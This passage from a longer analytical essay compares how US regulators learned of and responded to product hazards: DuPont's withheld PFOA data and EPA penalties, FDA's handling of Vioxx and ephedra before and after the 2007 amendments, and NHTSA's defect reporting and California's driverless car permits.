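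The memo also recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low doses. Shapira and Zingales accept that the executives were unsure how much harm they were doing, but point out that the company declined to find out. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

### Why so little reached EPA

In June 1991 DuPont set its own guideline for PFOA in drinking water at 1 ppb, a level it expected to harm nobody. That summer it measured 3.9 ppb in tap water from Lubeck, a town near its plant. By then DuPont had bought the town's old wells, but a new well 2.7 miles from the plant contained 2.4 ppb.

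DuPont considered sending EPA a substantial risk notice about the water but decided that it did not have to. In a January 2000 letter to General Electric, it argued that EPA already had toxicology studies from 3M and knew that the plant discharged PFOA into the Ohio River. It added that a 1990 letter to the agency's waste programme had mentioned PFOA in Lubeck's wells. The law does excuse a company from reporting what EPA already knows, but the 1990 letter mentioned the wells in passing and implied that the releases were over. EPA later called DuPont's reasons misleading because nobody had told the agency that people's tap water contained PFOA above the company's own guideline.

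Each company thus decided whether its own information was serious enough to report, and few seem to have applied a strict standard. In 1991 EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that searched their files and submitted what they should have reported earlier. It received about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. DuPont took part but did not submit the cord blood result.

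In May 1997, EPA also used its powers under the plant's hazardous waste permit to request all "known toxicological information" on PFOA directly from DuPont. DuPont answered a month later and again left out the cord blood results. EPA had investigative power but no way to tell that the answer was incomplete.

### How the documents got out

3M was the first company to come forward. In 1998 it told EPA that PFOS builds up in blood and sent studies showing liver damage in rats, according to a timeline by EWG, an environmental campaign group. EPA began auditing 3M's studies in 1999, and in May 2000 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, PFOA and related chemicals.

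DuPont's documents became public because a farmer's cows were dying. Wilbur Tennant's cattle drank from a creek below a DuPont landfill. After local officials and lawyers turned him away, he found Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and who agreed to meet him partly because his own grandmother had known the Tennants' neighbours. Bilott sued in 1999 and asked DuPont for everything it had on PFOA. DuPont refused until a court ordered it to comply, then sent him more than 110,000 pages. On March 6, 2001, Bilott sent EPA and other agencies a letter that was 972 pages long with its exhibits. DuPont asked a federal court to stop him from giving the government what he had found, but the court declined.

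Discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents, succeeded where the 1997 request had failed because it let Bilott read the company's own files, whereas EPA had relied on an answer that DuPont prepared. However, discovery starts only after someone has been hurt, suspects the cause and finds a lawyer, and companies often pay plaintiffs extra to keep quiet. Shapira and Zingales count four unlikely events that led to DuPont's punishment and note that four independent events with even odds would all occur only about 6% of the time. Those odds are invented, and only one of the events, Bilott's involvement, explains how EPA got the documents. The other three, such as a new West Virginia rule letting exposed people sue for the cost of medical tests, mainly raised what DuPont eventually paid.

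The lawsuits also produced new evidence. In 2004 DuPont settled a class action covering 70,000 people who lived near the plant, and agreed to pay for an independent scientific study. The lawyers persuaded their clients to make the cash award conditional on a medical examination, and nearly 70,000 people gave blood in return for $400 each. By 2012 the scientists had found a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont paid $671 million in 2017 to settle about 3,500 personal injury claims.

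### What silence cost

EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in July 2004 and a second that December. The most serious charge was that the company had withheld the 1981 cord blood result. The maximum fine for the alleged 7,204-day delay would have been $183.8 million. In December 2005 DuPont settled this and seven other charges, without admitting liability, for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects.

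Nakayama explained why EPA accepted much less. If a judge had decided that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt the agency's work, EPA's penalty policy would have divided the $183.8 million by 30. If the five-year statute of limitations had applied, the maximum would have fallen to $16.6 million. If DuPont had won both arguments, it would have been about $550,000. EPA might have recovered nothing for the tap water, because the paperwork for its 1991 amnesty was so confusing that the judge could not tell which violations the agency had forgiven. Given those risks, the settlement looks reasonable, and the weakness lay in the law and the amnesty.

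The projects achieved less than their budgets suggest. DuPont was to spend $5 million testing whether some of its products break down into PFOA, and $1.25 million on school chemistry. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the tests proved harder than expected, and in 2013 the last $1.5 million went towards university research instead.

Rich puts the $16.5 million total at less than 2% of DuPont's profit on PFOA that year. That implies a profit of more than $800 million, far above the company's internal 1984 estimate, and he does not explain the figure. The 1984 estimate is a safer basis. Even unadjusted for inflation or growth in production, it puts the settlement at one or two months of profit.

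The $16.5 million that DuPont paid in the EPA case in 2005 would have looked even smaller to an executive in 1984. Shapira and Zingales discount later penalties to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on safe investments at the time, which makes that payment worth about $2.3 million. The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million over its life. The lawsuits cost DuPont much more than the EPA case did, but everything it paid up to 2017, lawsuits included, was worth only about $100 million in 1984. On those numbers, the incinerator made financial sense only if executives thought the chance of being caught was at least 19%.

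Nakayama expected the penalty to deter other companies and noted that substantial risk notices had increased since the first complaint. But DuPont itself later paid another $3.3 million for failing to report possible health risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

3M's 2006 settlement with EPA was smaller, at $1,521,481 for 244 violations, or about $6,200 each. It covered many chemicals and included late reports of substantial risks. 3M had found the violations in a company-wide audit and disclosed them voluntarily. For all but ten, EPA made no finding on the substance. Leniency for companies that come forward is sensible, since EPA might otherwise never hear from them, but it also kept the penalty for late reporting low.

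### What happened after EPA knew

When 3M stopped supplying PFOA, DuPont built a factory in North Carolina and made its own. EPA began a priority review of the chemical in 2002, and in 2006 it persuaded DuPont, 3M and other companies to join a voluntary programme to phase out PFOA. DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013 and switched to GenX, though EPA had never ordered it to stop.

The agency did act sooner near the plant. Under a 2002 emergency order, DuPont had to provide clean water to anyone whose supply contained more than 150 ppb of PFOA. A team of state and DuPont scientists had set that threshold, which was 150 times the company's earlier guideline. Little Hocking, an Ohio community across the river, had about 7 ppb, so DuPont did not have to provide clean water there. EPA lowered the threshold to 0.5 ppb in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017. None of these orders required DuPont to stop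 using PFOA.

The EPA set national limits for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water on April 10, 2024 (NCC Washington Report, *EPA Announces Implementation Delay for PFAS Regulations*, 2025). Each limit is 4 parts per trillion, less than a thirty-thousandth of the 2002 threshold. Water suppliers, not the companies that made the chemicals, must find and remove them. A separate rule that month designated both chemicals as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which can make polluters pay for cleaning up contaminated sites. The waste industry challenged that rule and lost in August 2026 (Quinn, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*, 2026).

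The drinking water limits are less settled. Suppliers have until April 2029 to comply, and EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) proposes to give those that ask until April 2031. In May 2026 the agency also proposed to rescind four other PFAS standards, including the one for GenX. According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a federal appeals court heard a challenge to the 2024 rule on September 18, 2026. EPA may also lack information about where the chemicals come from. Two former officials said it had stalled a survey of which industries discharge PFAS in their wastewater (PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026)).

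| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont has evidence that PFOA reaches the human fetus (June 1981) | EPA receives it (March 2001) | Reporting delay of 19 years 9 months |
| DuPont confirms PFOA in public tap water (June 1984) | EPA receives the results (March 2001) | Reporting delay of 16 years 9 months |
| EPA receives Bilott's documents (March 2001) | National drinking water limits (April 2024) | Action delay of 23 years 1 month |

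The action delay would fall to about a year if the 2002 order were counted as the first restriction, but that order hardly counts as one because it left Little Hocking's water untreated. 3M reported PFOS in 1998, and a national limit followed about 26 years later.

### Did disclosure work?

Disclosure arguably did lead to action. 3M announced its withdrawal about two years after its 1998 submissions, and DuPont stopped using PFOA eleven years before the national limits. Neither company waited for an order. A formal ban could easily have taken as long and then failed in court, as the asbestos ban did. National surveys have since found much less PFOA and PFOS in Americans' blood.

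But by the time EPA learned what DuPont knew, it was too late to prevent most of the exposure. Researchers had found PFOA in 95% of the Americans they tested and in polar bears near the North Pole, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. Washington Works alone had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it by 2003. The voluntary withdrawals were also incomplete. DuPont started producing PFOA despite 3M's exit, and when it later phased PFOA out, it substituted a chemical with problems of its own. The companies were under pressure from an EPA investigation as well as from publicity, and DuPont also faced lawsuits on behalf of tens of thousands of people.

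DuPont's long silence probably did more damage than the slow response that followed. DuPont took about twelve years to stop using PFOA after Bilott's letter. If EPA had received the cord blood result in 1981 and the same twelve years had followed, DuPont would have stopped in 1993, two decades earlier than it did. That estimate may be optimistic, because in 1981 no class action was pressuring the company, and EPA was about to spend the rest of the decade trying to ban asbestos.

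## Medicines and diet supplements: one agency with different powers

Drug companies have less discretion than DuPont, which could decide for itself whether PFOA in tap water was serious enough to report. When a drug company hears that a patient has suffered a serious harm that the drug's label does not mention, it must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, even if it doubts that the drug caused the harm.

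FDA also regulates diet supplements, but until December 2007 their makers did not have to report injuries. A medicine generally needs FDA's approval before it goes on sale, and FDA can later withdraw that approval. A supplement needs no approval, and FDA has to prove that it is dangerous before removing it from sale. In 2007 Congress gave FDA new powers to act on a medicine without withdrawing its approval, such as ordering a new warning. Comparing medicines with supplements, and medicines before and after 2007, gives some idea of how useful these powers are.

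### How FDA learns of injuries

Besides the urgent 15-day reports, drug companies send FDA reports of other adverse events every three months for a drug's first three years on the market and once a year after that, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006). Doctors and patients can also report, but they don't have to.

FDA receives more reports in two hours than EPA received substantial risk notices in a year. It receives more than 2 million reports a year about medicines (Medical Xpress' *Study finds less than a third of FDA regulatory actions are backed* (2022)) and about 6 million about everything it regulates. In March 2026 FDA began merging seven databases into one that publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly. The merger did not change companies' reporting duties (Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026)).

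FDA's staff can't treat each of these reports as a warning, so they look for safety signals. A signal is information that suggests a new link between a medicine and a harm, or a new aspect of a known link, and deserves investigation (*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*). It can come from patients' reports, published studies or health records. FDA's safety evaluators, who are mostly pharmacists, then search the database for similar cases and check each one for other explanations, such as another drug the patient was taking. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how common the harm is among the drug's users. The office that approved the drug usually decides what to do.

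Analysts can also use statistics to find harms that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Suppose that 50 of a drug's 1,000 reports (5%) concern liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports on all other drugs. That ratio of five is a reason to investigate, but the drug may not be the cause. For example, a news story may have prompted doctors to report liver failure in patients on that drug. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial from October 2026, cautions that such a ratio reflects the reporting process as much as the drug, and recommends repeating the analysis in other countries' databases.

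### Why reports cannot show rates

FDA cannot tell from reports alone how many cases went unreported or how many people take a drug, so a drug with fewer reports may have a higher rate of cases. Suppose FDA has 200 reports of liver failure in people taking drug A and 100 in people taking drug B. Four million people take drug A, and doctors report one case in ten, so there were 2,000 cases, or 5 for every 10,000 patients. One million people take drug B, and doctors report one case in a hundred, so there were 10,000 cases, or 100 for every 10,000 patients. Drug B has half as many reports as drug A, but its rate is twenty times higher.

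Even with an accurate rate, FDA could not tell how many cases the drug caused, because some patients would have fallen ill anyway. It would also need to know how often similar people who did not take the drug fell ill.

This problem is worst when the harm is a common illness. In 2001 the FDA's safety staff reviewed reports of heart attacks and similar events in people taking the painkiller Vioxx. Many took it for arthritis, which mostly affects older people, who have more heart attacks anyway. The staff concluded that they could not establish from the available data whether Vioxx was responsible.

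Reports were much more useful for Bextra, another anti-inflammatory painkiller, because the suspected harm was a rare and serious skin reaction. FDA staff combined the reports with data on how many people used the drug, and estimated in March 2004 that the risk of this reaction was 8 to 13 times higher than with similar drugs. They found no reported cases for one competitor, Mobic. A reporting system can therefore be good at finding unusual injuries and still miss a drug that causes many injuries of a more common kind.

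### Vioxx

FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. It seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. To confirm this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR with about 8,000 rheumatoid arthritis patients, who took either a high dose of Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Merck finished the trial in March 2000 and gave FDA the results in June. The patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen.

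Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five in every thousand Vioxx patients had a heart attack, compared with one in every thousand on naproxen. Vioxx might have caused four of the five, or naproxen might have prevented four in its own group. A third group taking a placebo could have shown which explanation was right, but those patients would have had no pain relief. A separate placebo trial in Alzheimer's patients had found no extra risk after 14 months, which gave Merck's explanation some support at the time.

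FDA's outside advisers discussed the results in February 2001. Adding a warning to the label then took fourteen months of intense negotiation, according to *Vioxx's History and the Need for Better Procedures and Better Testing* (Gilhooley, 2007). In the PBS interview *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock*, a senior official recalled that the agency had been sceptical of Merck's explanation but had negotiated the wording with the company anyway. The label changed 22 months after FDA received the results, on April 11, 2002. The new label described the heart attacks and recommended against long-term use of the high dose.

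Vioxx stayed on sale until a different trial, of patients at risk of colon polyps, compared it with a placebo. Heart attacks and strokes became more common among the Vioxx patients after 18 months of treatment. Merck told FDA on September 28, 2004, that it would withdraw the drug, and did so two days later. By then pharmacies had filled more than 100 million prescriptions, and FDA had never imposed a binding restriction.

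FDA made sure that Merck's trials monitored patients' hearts carefully, and without that monitoring the evidence might have come later. But Merck was running the polyp trial to find a new use for Vioxx, and FDA had no general power to demand a safety trial of a drug already on sale. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA office that approves new drugs, therefore overstated the agency's role when she told the Senate that the withdrawal resulted from FDA's vigilance in requiring long-term trials.

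### How many people Vioxx harmed

David Graham, a scientist in FDA's drug safety office, gave the best-known estimates at the same Senate hearing (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). An estimate of this kind multiplies the number of people who took the drug by their normal rate of heart attacks and by the proportion by which the drug raised that rate. If a million people take a drug for a year and would normally have 10,000 heart attacks, a drug that multiplies the risk by 1.5 causes another 5,000, and one that multiplies it by 3.7 causes another 27,000.

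In a study with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital system, Graham compared patients on Vioxx with patients on its main competitor, Celebrex. The risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 1.5 times as high at the low dose of Vioxx and 3.7 times as high at the high dose. Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 such cases in the United States. When Graham used the risks found in Merck's own two trials, the estimate rose to between 88,000 and 139,000. He thought that 30% to 40% of those people had probably died, which implies between 26,000 and 56,000 deaths.

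The higher range depends partly on VIGOR, so it is too high if naproxen gave patients any protection. The lower estimate comes from comparing Vioxx with Celebrex, a drug in the same class, so it understates the harm if Celebrex also raised the risk of heart attacks. The true number is very uncertain, but even the lowest estimate is large for a painkiller that had substitutes.

### What FDA could and could not order

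Before 2007, FDA could refuse to approve a drug or could later withdraw approval, but it had little explicit authority in between. It could ask a company to change a label or limit distribution, and companies usually negotiated to avoid something worse. The threat behind these requests was weak, since FDA rarely used its power to withdraw approval. Between 2000 and early 2006, companies took ten drugs off the market for safety reasons, and all ten withdrawals were formally voluntary.

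Withdrawal was also hard to justify on moderate evidence. After VIGOR, FDA had good reason to warn doctors and demand another trial, but much less reason to take the drug away from every patient.

FDA could require a study after approval in only a few situations, such as when it had approved a drug for a serious illness early, on limited evidence. Otherwise it relied on companies' promises to do studies. Companies completed only 24% of their post-approval studies between 1991 and 2003, by one estimate that GAO cites. For several years FDA tried to persuade the makers of two eczema creams to study whether long-term use caused cancer. FDA could not easily do such studies itself, because a long-term safety trial cost an estimated $3 million to $7 million and its budget for outside safety research was less than $1 million a year.

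These limits do not fully explain the slow response to Vioxx. The office that had approved a drug, with 715 staff, also decided whether to act against it. The safety office had 106 staff and could only advise. It had eight directors in ten years and kept no record of whether anyone followed its recommendations. Some of its staff said their reports fell into a "black hole", a phrase an EPA scientist later used for substantial risk notices.

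Graham testified that managers pressed him to soften his conclusion that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx, and that the head of the approving office pointed out that FDA was not contemplating such a warning. Kweder said that colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. Whichever account is fairer, FDA's managers did not think in the summer of 2004 that Vioxx needed stronger action. In August the agency approved it for children with rheumatoid arthritis.

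FDA was also slow when its legal authority was clear. The diabetes drug Rezulin was withdrawn in Britain in December 1997 because of liver failure, but it stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. Its maker earned about $2 million a day from it, or roughly $1.6 billion between those dates. FDA had relied on risk-management measures that Graham called "utterly ineffective".

Warnings often fail to change what doctors prescribe, which limits how useful the power to order them is. Graham said the 2002 label had no effect on prescriptions of high-dose Vioxx. FDA changed the label of the heartburn drug Propulsid several times because the drug could disturb the heart's rhythm. Researchers compared prescriptions before and after one of these changes, in 1998, and found no significant fall in the share of users who should not have been taking the drug.

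### The 2007 amendments

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 filled much of the gap. It let FDA require companies to run studies and clinical trials of a safety concern after approval, and to change a label (OHDSI 2025, a presentation to a network of health data researchers). It also set deadlines for negotiating a label change and let FDA impose its own version if the two sides did not agree (AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*), so a company could no longer delay a warning simply by continuing to argue about the wording.

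FDA could also require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a programme that adds requirements beyond the label, such as training that doctors must complete before they prescribe a drug. It had approved 284 of these programmes by September 2019, according to *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*.

Congress also told FDA to build a national system for finding risks in health care data, and the agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008. Sentinel uses insurance claims and electronic health records held by many organisations. With these data, researchers could have counted how many people filled a Vioxx prescription and how many of them later went to hospital with a heart attack, then done the same for people taking another painkiller. These counts supply the number of users and the comparison group that adverse event reports lack, and they don't depend on a doctor deciding to report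 anything.

Sentinel cannot answer every question, because doctors do not prescribe drugs at random. If they give one painkiller mainly to patients with weak hearts, those patients will have more heart attacks than other patients even if the drug is harmless. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but insurance claims may not show whether someone smokes. So when FDA has a concern, it first decides whether Sentinel's data are good enough to investigate it.

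### How often signals lead to action

The 2007 Act also required FDA to publish the signals it found in its reporting database, so outsiders could track them. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the BMJ, followed all 603 that FDA published from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021, FDA had reached a decision on 413. It had taken action on 322 of these (78%), and had changed the drug's label in all but three.

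That is a much better record than EPA has with its notices. But FDA publishes only the signals it has already judged worth pursuing, about 48 in a typical year, so the 78% is little guide to what happens to the millions of reports behind them. The proportion is also lower when signals still under review are included. FDA had acted on 53% of all 603 signals, although it had resolved 93% of those at least three years old.

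The researchers examined 82 signals from 2014 and 2015 more closely to see whether other evidence supported FDA's decisions. Of the 76 that FDA had resolved, 57 had relevant published research, and at least one study supported the decision in 17 of those cases. Sentinel had published relevant assessments for only four, and none supported the regulatory action. FDA may have had unpublished data that the researchers could not see, but Sentinel had played little visible part in these decisions years after its launch.

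FDA can now act quickly in some cases. One signal on its list for July to September 2025 concerned Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, after a patient's liver injury led to a blocked vein. In November FDA announced a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about serious liver injury, and limited the treatment to patients who could still walk (FDA's *July September 2025 New Safety Information or Potential Signals*). Several other signals on the list were still under evaluation. The list does not give the date FDA first heard of each danger, so it does not show the full delay before FDA acted.

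### Did the new powers make FDA faster?

In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) tracked through the end of 2024 all 560 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. They recorded when FDA first took a major safety action on each drug, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or a public safety announcement. FDA took such an action on 130 of the drugs (23%).

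| | Approved before the new powers took effect | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 164 | 396 |
| Major safety action within five years | 34 (21%) | 57 (14%) |
| Median time to that action | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

The difference in the last row is statistically significant, but it covers only drugs on which FDA acted within five years. Across all 560 drugs, after adjusting for differences between them, the time to a first action was 60% shorter under the new law. The plausible range was from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so the study could not rule out no change. The result is also compatible with a large improvement, though it is often summarised as no effect.

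The study also does not count ordinary label warnings as major actions, so it leaves out much of what the new powers were for. Ordinary warnings are far more common than major actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs that FDA granted accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. It found that 33 later received new ordinary warnings, while only 6 received boxed warnings and 2 left the market for safety reasons. If the power to order labels mainly sped up ordinary warnings, Doernberg and colleagues would have missed most of its effect.

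They also measured time from a drug's approval, not from the day FDA learned of a danger. A shorter time could therefore mean that FDA responded sooner or that someone discovered the harm sooner. Drugs for which FDA had required a study at approval had their first major action in about a third of the time it took for other drugs. Perhaps the studies revealed dangers early, but FDA may also have required them for drugs it already distrusted.

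Detecting a drug's harms sooner does not seem to guarantee a faster response once they are reported. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examined withdrawals worldwide. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was three years. That interval was no shorter for drugs whose harms were reported sooner after launch. The review covers only drugs that some country eventually withdrew, so it cannot show how often regulators ignored a danger altogether.

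### Required studies still run late

Turning promises into legal requirements has not made companies finish every study on time. In fiscal year 2024, 70% of the required studies still open were on schedule (RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements commitments progressing on schedule*). Of the 316 studies that FDA had required in 2018, companies had completed 35%, and 24% were late. Most of the rest presumably had distant deadlines, since a study of long-term effects can't finish quickly. The 35% completion rate therefore isn't directly comparable with the 24% completion rate from before the Act.

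*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that 40% of the studies FDA required for cancer drugs it had approved early arrived late or were behind schedule. Regulators can legally enforce these deadlines but rarely do, and companies have little reason to fear losing approval if officials are unwilling to revoke it. A company can usually keep selling the drug while its study is late, so finishing on time can cost it more than finishing late if the study might reveal a serious danger.

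### Ephedra

The herb ephedra contains ephedrine, a stimulant that can raise blood pressure and heart rate. In the 1990s, companies sold ephedra in weight-loss pills, often with caffeine. The industry estimated that Americans consumed as many as 3 billion servings a year.

These pills came under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which made manufacturers responsible for the safety of their products but did not require them to test the products, tell FDA what they were selling or report injuries. To remove a supplement, FDA had to show that it presented a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people used it as the label recommended. In court, the government had to prove every element of its case, much as EPA did with chemicals. The health secretary could also ban a supplement immediately as an imminent hazard, but had never done so when Crosse (2003)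 described the system to Congress for GAO in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra*.

FDA depended on voluntary reports, and one estimate it commissioned found that it received them in less than 1% of cases. Even so, it received 2,277 reports about ephedra between February 1993 and July 2003, fifteen times as many as for the next most reported herbal supplement. Poison control centres received another 1,428 in 2002 alone, which they did not have to pass on to FDA.

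In June 1997 FDA proposed a rule to limit the dose, forbid combinations with caffeine and other stimulants, and require warnings. In July 1999 GAO criticised the evidence for the proposed limits. FDA had based the maximum dose on only 13 adverse event reports. Partly because of this criticism, FDA dropped the limits on dose and length of use in 2000, and the rest of the rule made no progress.

### What Metabolife had on file

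Metabolife, the largest seller of ephedra pills, kept notes of complaints made to its customer telephone line. In April 1998 its president told FDA that it had never received notice of a serious health problem caused by its main product, Metabolife 356. In February 1999 its lawyer assured the agency that it had never been made aware of any adverse health events. By then the company had at least 138 reports of significant harm, including heart attacks, strokes and seizures, according to *Adverse Event Reports from Metabolife* (2002), prepared by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government Reform.

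Members of Congress began asking for the complaints in 1999. On July 30, 2002, Metabolife admitted that it knew of 78 "unproven, anecdotal allegations" of strokes, heart attacks, seizures and deaths. Two weeks later, newspapers reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether the company had lied to FDA. Metabolife then handed over more than 13,000 reports. A drug company would have had to report the most serious of them within 15 days.

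GAO later counted 14,684 call records that described at least one adverse event. They included 18 reports of heart attacks, 26 of strokes, 43 of seizures and 5 of deaths. The House Committee on Government Reform counted slightly differently and found three deaths. In 97% of the serious cases in which the caller gave a dose, the dose was no higher than the label recommended. This mattered legally because FDA had to show a danger at the recommended dose.

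Metabolife hired three reviewers, and all three concluded that the records did not show that ephedra was dangerous. They had a point, since some of the product's many users would have had heart attacks or strokes anyway. But Metabolife had kept less informative records than it could have. Nearly 90% of the significant reports lacked basic facts such as the caller's age or sex or the date. More than 98% showed no sign that the company had asked for medical records.

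The complaints could have helped FDA most in 1999, when it was defending a dose limit based on 13 cases. They might not have saved the rule, because many of the call notes were nearly useless. But FDA could have contacted patients while their memories were fresh and their medical records recent. The company's silence probably lengthened both the reporting delay and the action delay.

### The ban and the reporting law

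FDA concluded in March 2000 that ephedra supplements were a significant public health hazard, but did not ban them for almost four more years. During that time some sellers withdrew their products, and General Nutrition Centers, the largest specialist retailer, stopped stocking ephedra. Illinois banned it in 2003. FDA issued its own ban in February 2004, effective that April. This was the first time the agency had banned a supplement ingredient as an unreasonable risk.

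Nutraceutical, a supplement company, challenged the ban. In April 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that FDA should not have weighed ephedra's risks against its benefits, and that the agency had not proved that a daily dose of 10 milligrams or less was dangerous. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in August 2006. The court held that a risk can be unreasonable because the benefits are too small to justify it, and that FDA had enough evidence to ban ephedra at every dose. The word "unreasonable" had been an obstacle for EPA, which had to weigh the costs of restricting useful chemicals, but it made FDA's case easier because ephedra offered little beyond modest, short-term weight loss.

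In December 2006 Congress required supplement makers to report serious adverse events to FDA within 15 business days, starting a year later. The requirement closed the gap that Metabolife had exploited, so FDA would learn of dangerous supplements sooner. But it did not introduce approval before sale, and FDA still bore the burden of proof when it sought to ban a supplement.

### What the comparison can establish

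| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Merck finishes the VIGOR trial (March 2000) | FDA receives the results (June 2000) | 3 months |
| FDA receives the VIGOR results (June 2000) | Merck and FDA change the Vioxx label (April 2002) | 1 year 10 months |
| FDA receives the VIGOR results (June 2000) | Merck withdraws Vioxx (September 2004) | 4 years 3 months |
| Earliest complaints in Metabolife's records (May 1997) | FDA receives the records (August 2002) | 5 years 3 months |
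| FDA proposes limits on ephedra (June 1997) | The ban takes effect (April 2004) | 6 years 10 months |

The reporting duty on drug companies made a clear difference. Merck reported a serious finding within about three months, while Metabolife withheld the complaints it received for years and denied having them. The duty was probably not the only reason. Merck had to deal with FDA over every new drug and every new use of an old one, so it could have lost far more by misleading the agency than a company selling one main product that needed no licence.

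Ephedrine is a closer comparison, because FDA regulated it under both systems. In September 2001 the agency barred certain non-prescription drugs that combined ephedrine with another stimulant or a painkiller. Supplements combining ephedra with caffeine remained legal until the 2004 ban, more than two and a half years later, although FDA had proposed in 1997 to forbid the combination. The scientific evidence about the stimulant was much the same, so the law probably accounts for a good part of the difference. But the supplement industry was also a determined opponent, and nobody can separate the effect of its opposition from that of the legal burden.

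The rest of the comparison is less clear-cut because medicines and supplements differ in many other ways. Drug companies run trials before approval, and doctors who prescribe a medicine can notice when it harms a patient. People who buy a diet pill may never mention it to a doctor. A medicine that treats a serious illness can also be worth keeping despite serious side effects, so a longer delay may reflect a harder decision.

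The Vioxx case suggests that intermediate powers have some limits. If FDA had been able to order a new label in 2000, it could have avoided most of the fourteen months of negotiation. But the negotiated label did not reduce high-dose prescriptions, and managers at the agency thought it was sufficient. The power to order a trial might have helped more, because the evidence was uncertain and Merck had little reason to look for proof that its drug caused heart attacks. But the risk in the polyp trial appeared only after 18 months of treatment, so a trial would have taken years to give an answer, and sales would have continued in the meantime.

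The period after 2007 provides better evidence that these powers are useful, because FDA has since changed labels in response to most of the signals it has resolved. But FDA had negotiated label changes before 2007, and no study has established how many of the later changes companies would have accepted without the threat of an order. The Vioxx scandal may also have made officials more cautious and companies more willing to agree, in which case warnings would have come sooner even without the new law.

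## Cars: defect reports and driverless permits

When the FDA received the Vioxx results in 2000, it could not order a new warning or another trial. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, could order recalls. It received complaints about a faulty General Motors (GM) ignition switch for more than ten years before the company recalled the cars in 2014, but it never opened an investigation.

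California, by contrast, requires companies to have a permit to run driverless cars on public roads, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend or narrow that permit immediately. It did so 22 days after a collision involving the operator Cruise in 2023, and six days after cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, drove into a construction zone in 2026.

### What carmakers report

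In August 2000 the tyre maker Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers. NHTSA soon had reports of 148 deaths, according to *Firestone Tire Recall*, a briefing for Congress by Bass and Thompson. Less than three months after the recall, Congress passed the *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000).

Ford had already started replacing the tyres in other countries in 1999. The consumer group Public Citizen testified that Ford did this without Firestone, which feared that a recall abroad would oblige it to notify NHTSA. But NHTSA did receive a warning from an insurance researcher, who emailed the agency about the tyre failures. It thanked him but took no action until early 2000, around the time a Houston television station broadcast the story. The TREAD Act dealt mainly with what companies had to report, and much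 less with how the agency handled the reports.

Under the Act's rules, larger carmakers send NHTSA quarterly counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from dealers. They also report every claim that a defect killed or injured someone, and send copies of "non-dealer field reports", which describe individual failures and often come from a company's own staff. They must report a foreign recall within five days. Small manufacturers report much less.

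Most of this information arrives slowly. According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, the counts for the first quarter of 2026 were due on June 3 and the field reports on June 17, so NHTSA might not learn of a failure that happened on January 1 for more than five months.

### The power to order a recall

The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* sets out how NHTSA can force a recall. The agency makes an initial decision that a car has a safety defect and gives the manufacturer its evidence. The manufacturer can argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. If NHTSA still finds a safety defect, it makes a final decision and orders the company to notify owners and fix the cars. NHTSA has the burden of proof, and the cars normally stay on the road during this process.

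The same law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA and owners if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. Companies start most recalls this way, often after pressure from the agency. Even in these recalls, the company must offer a free remedy.

The programme failed on the ignition switch, but it regularly got dangerous cars repaired. NHTSA credits its defects office with 1,060 investigations in about ten years, leading to 1,889 recalls of more than 129 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. The office did this with eight people screening complaints, four analysing manufacturers' data and sixteen investigating.

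### The ignition switch

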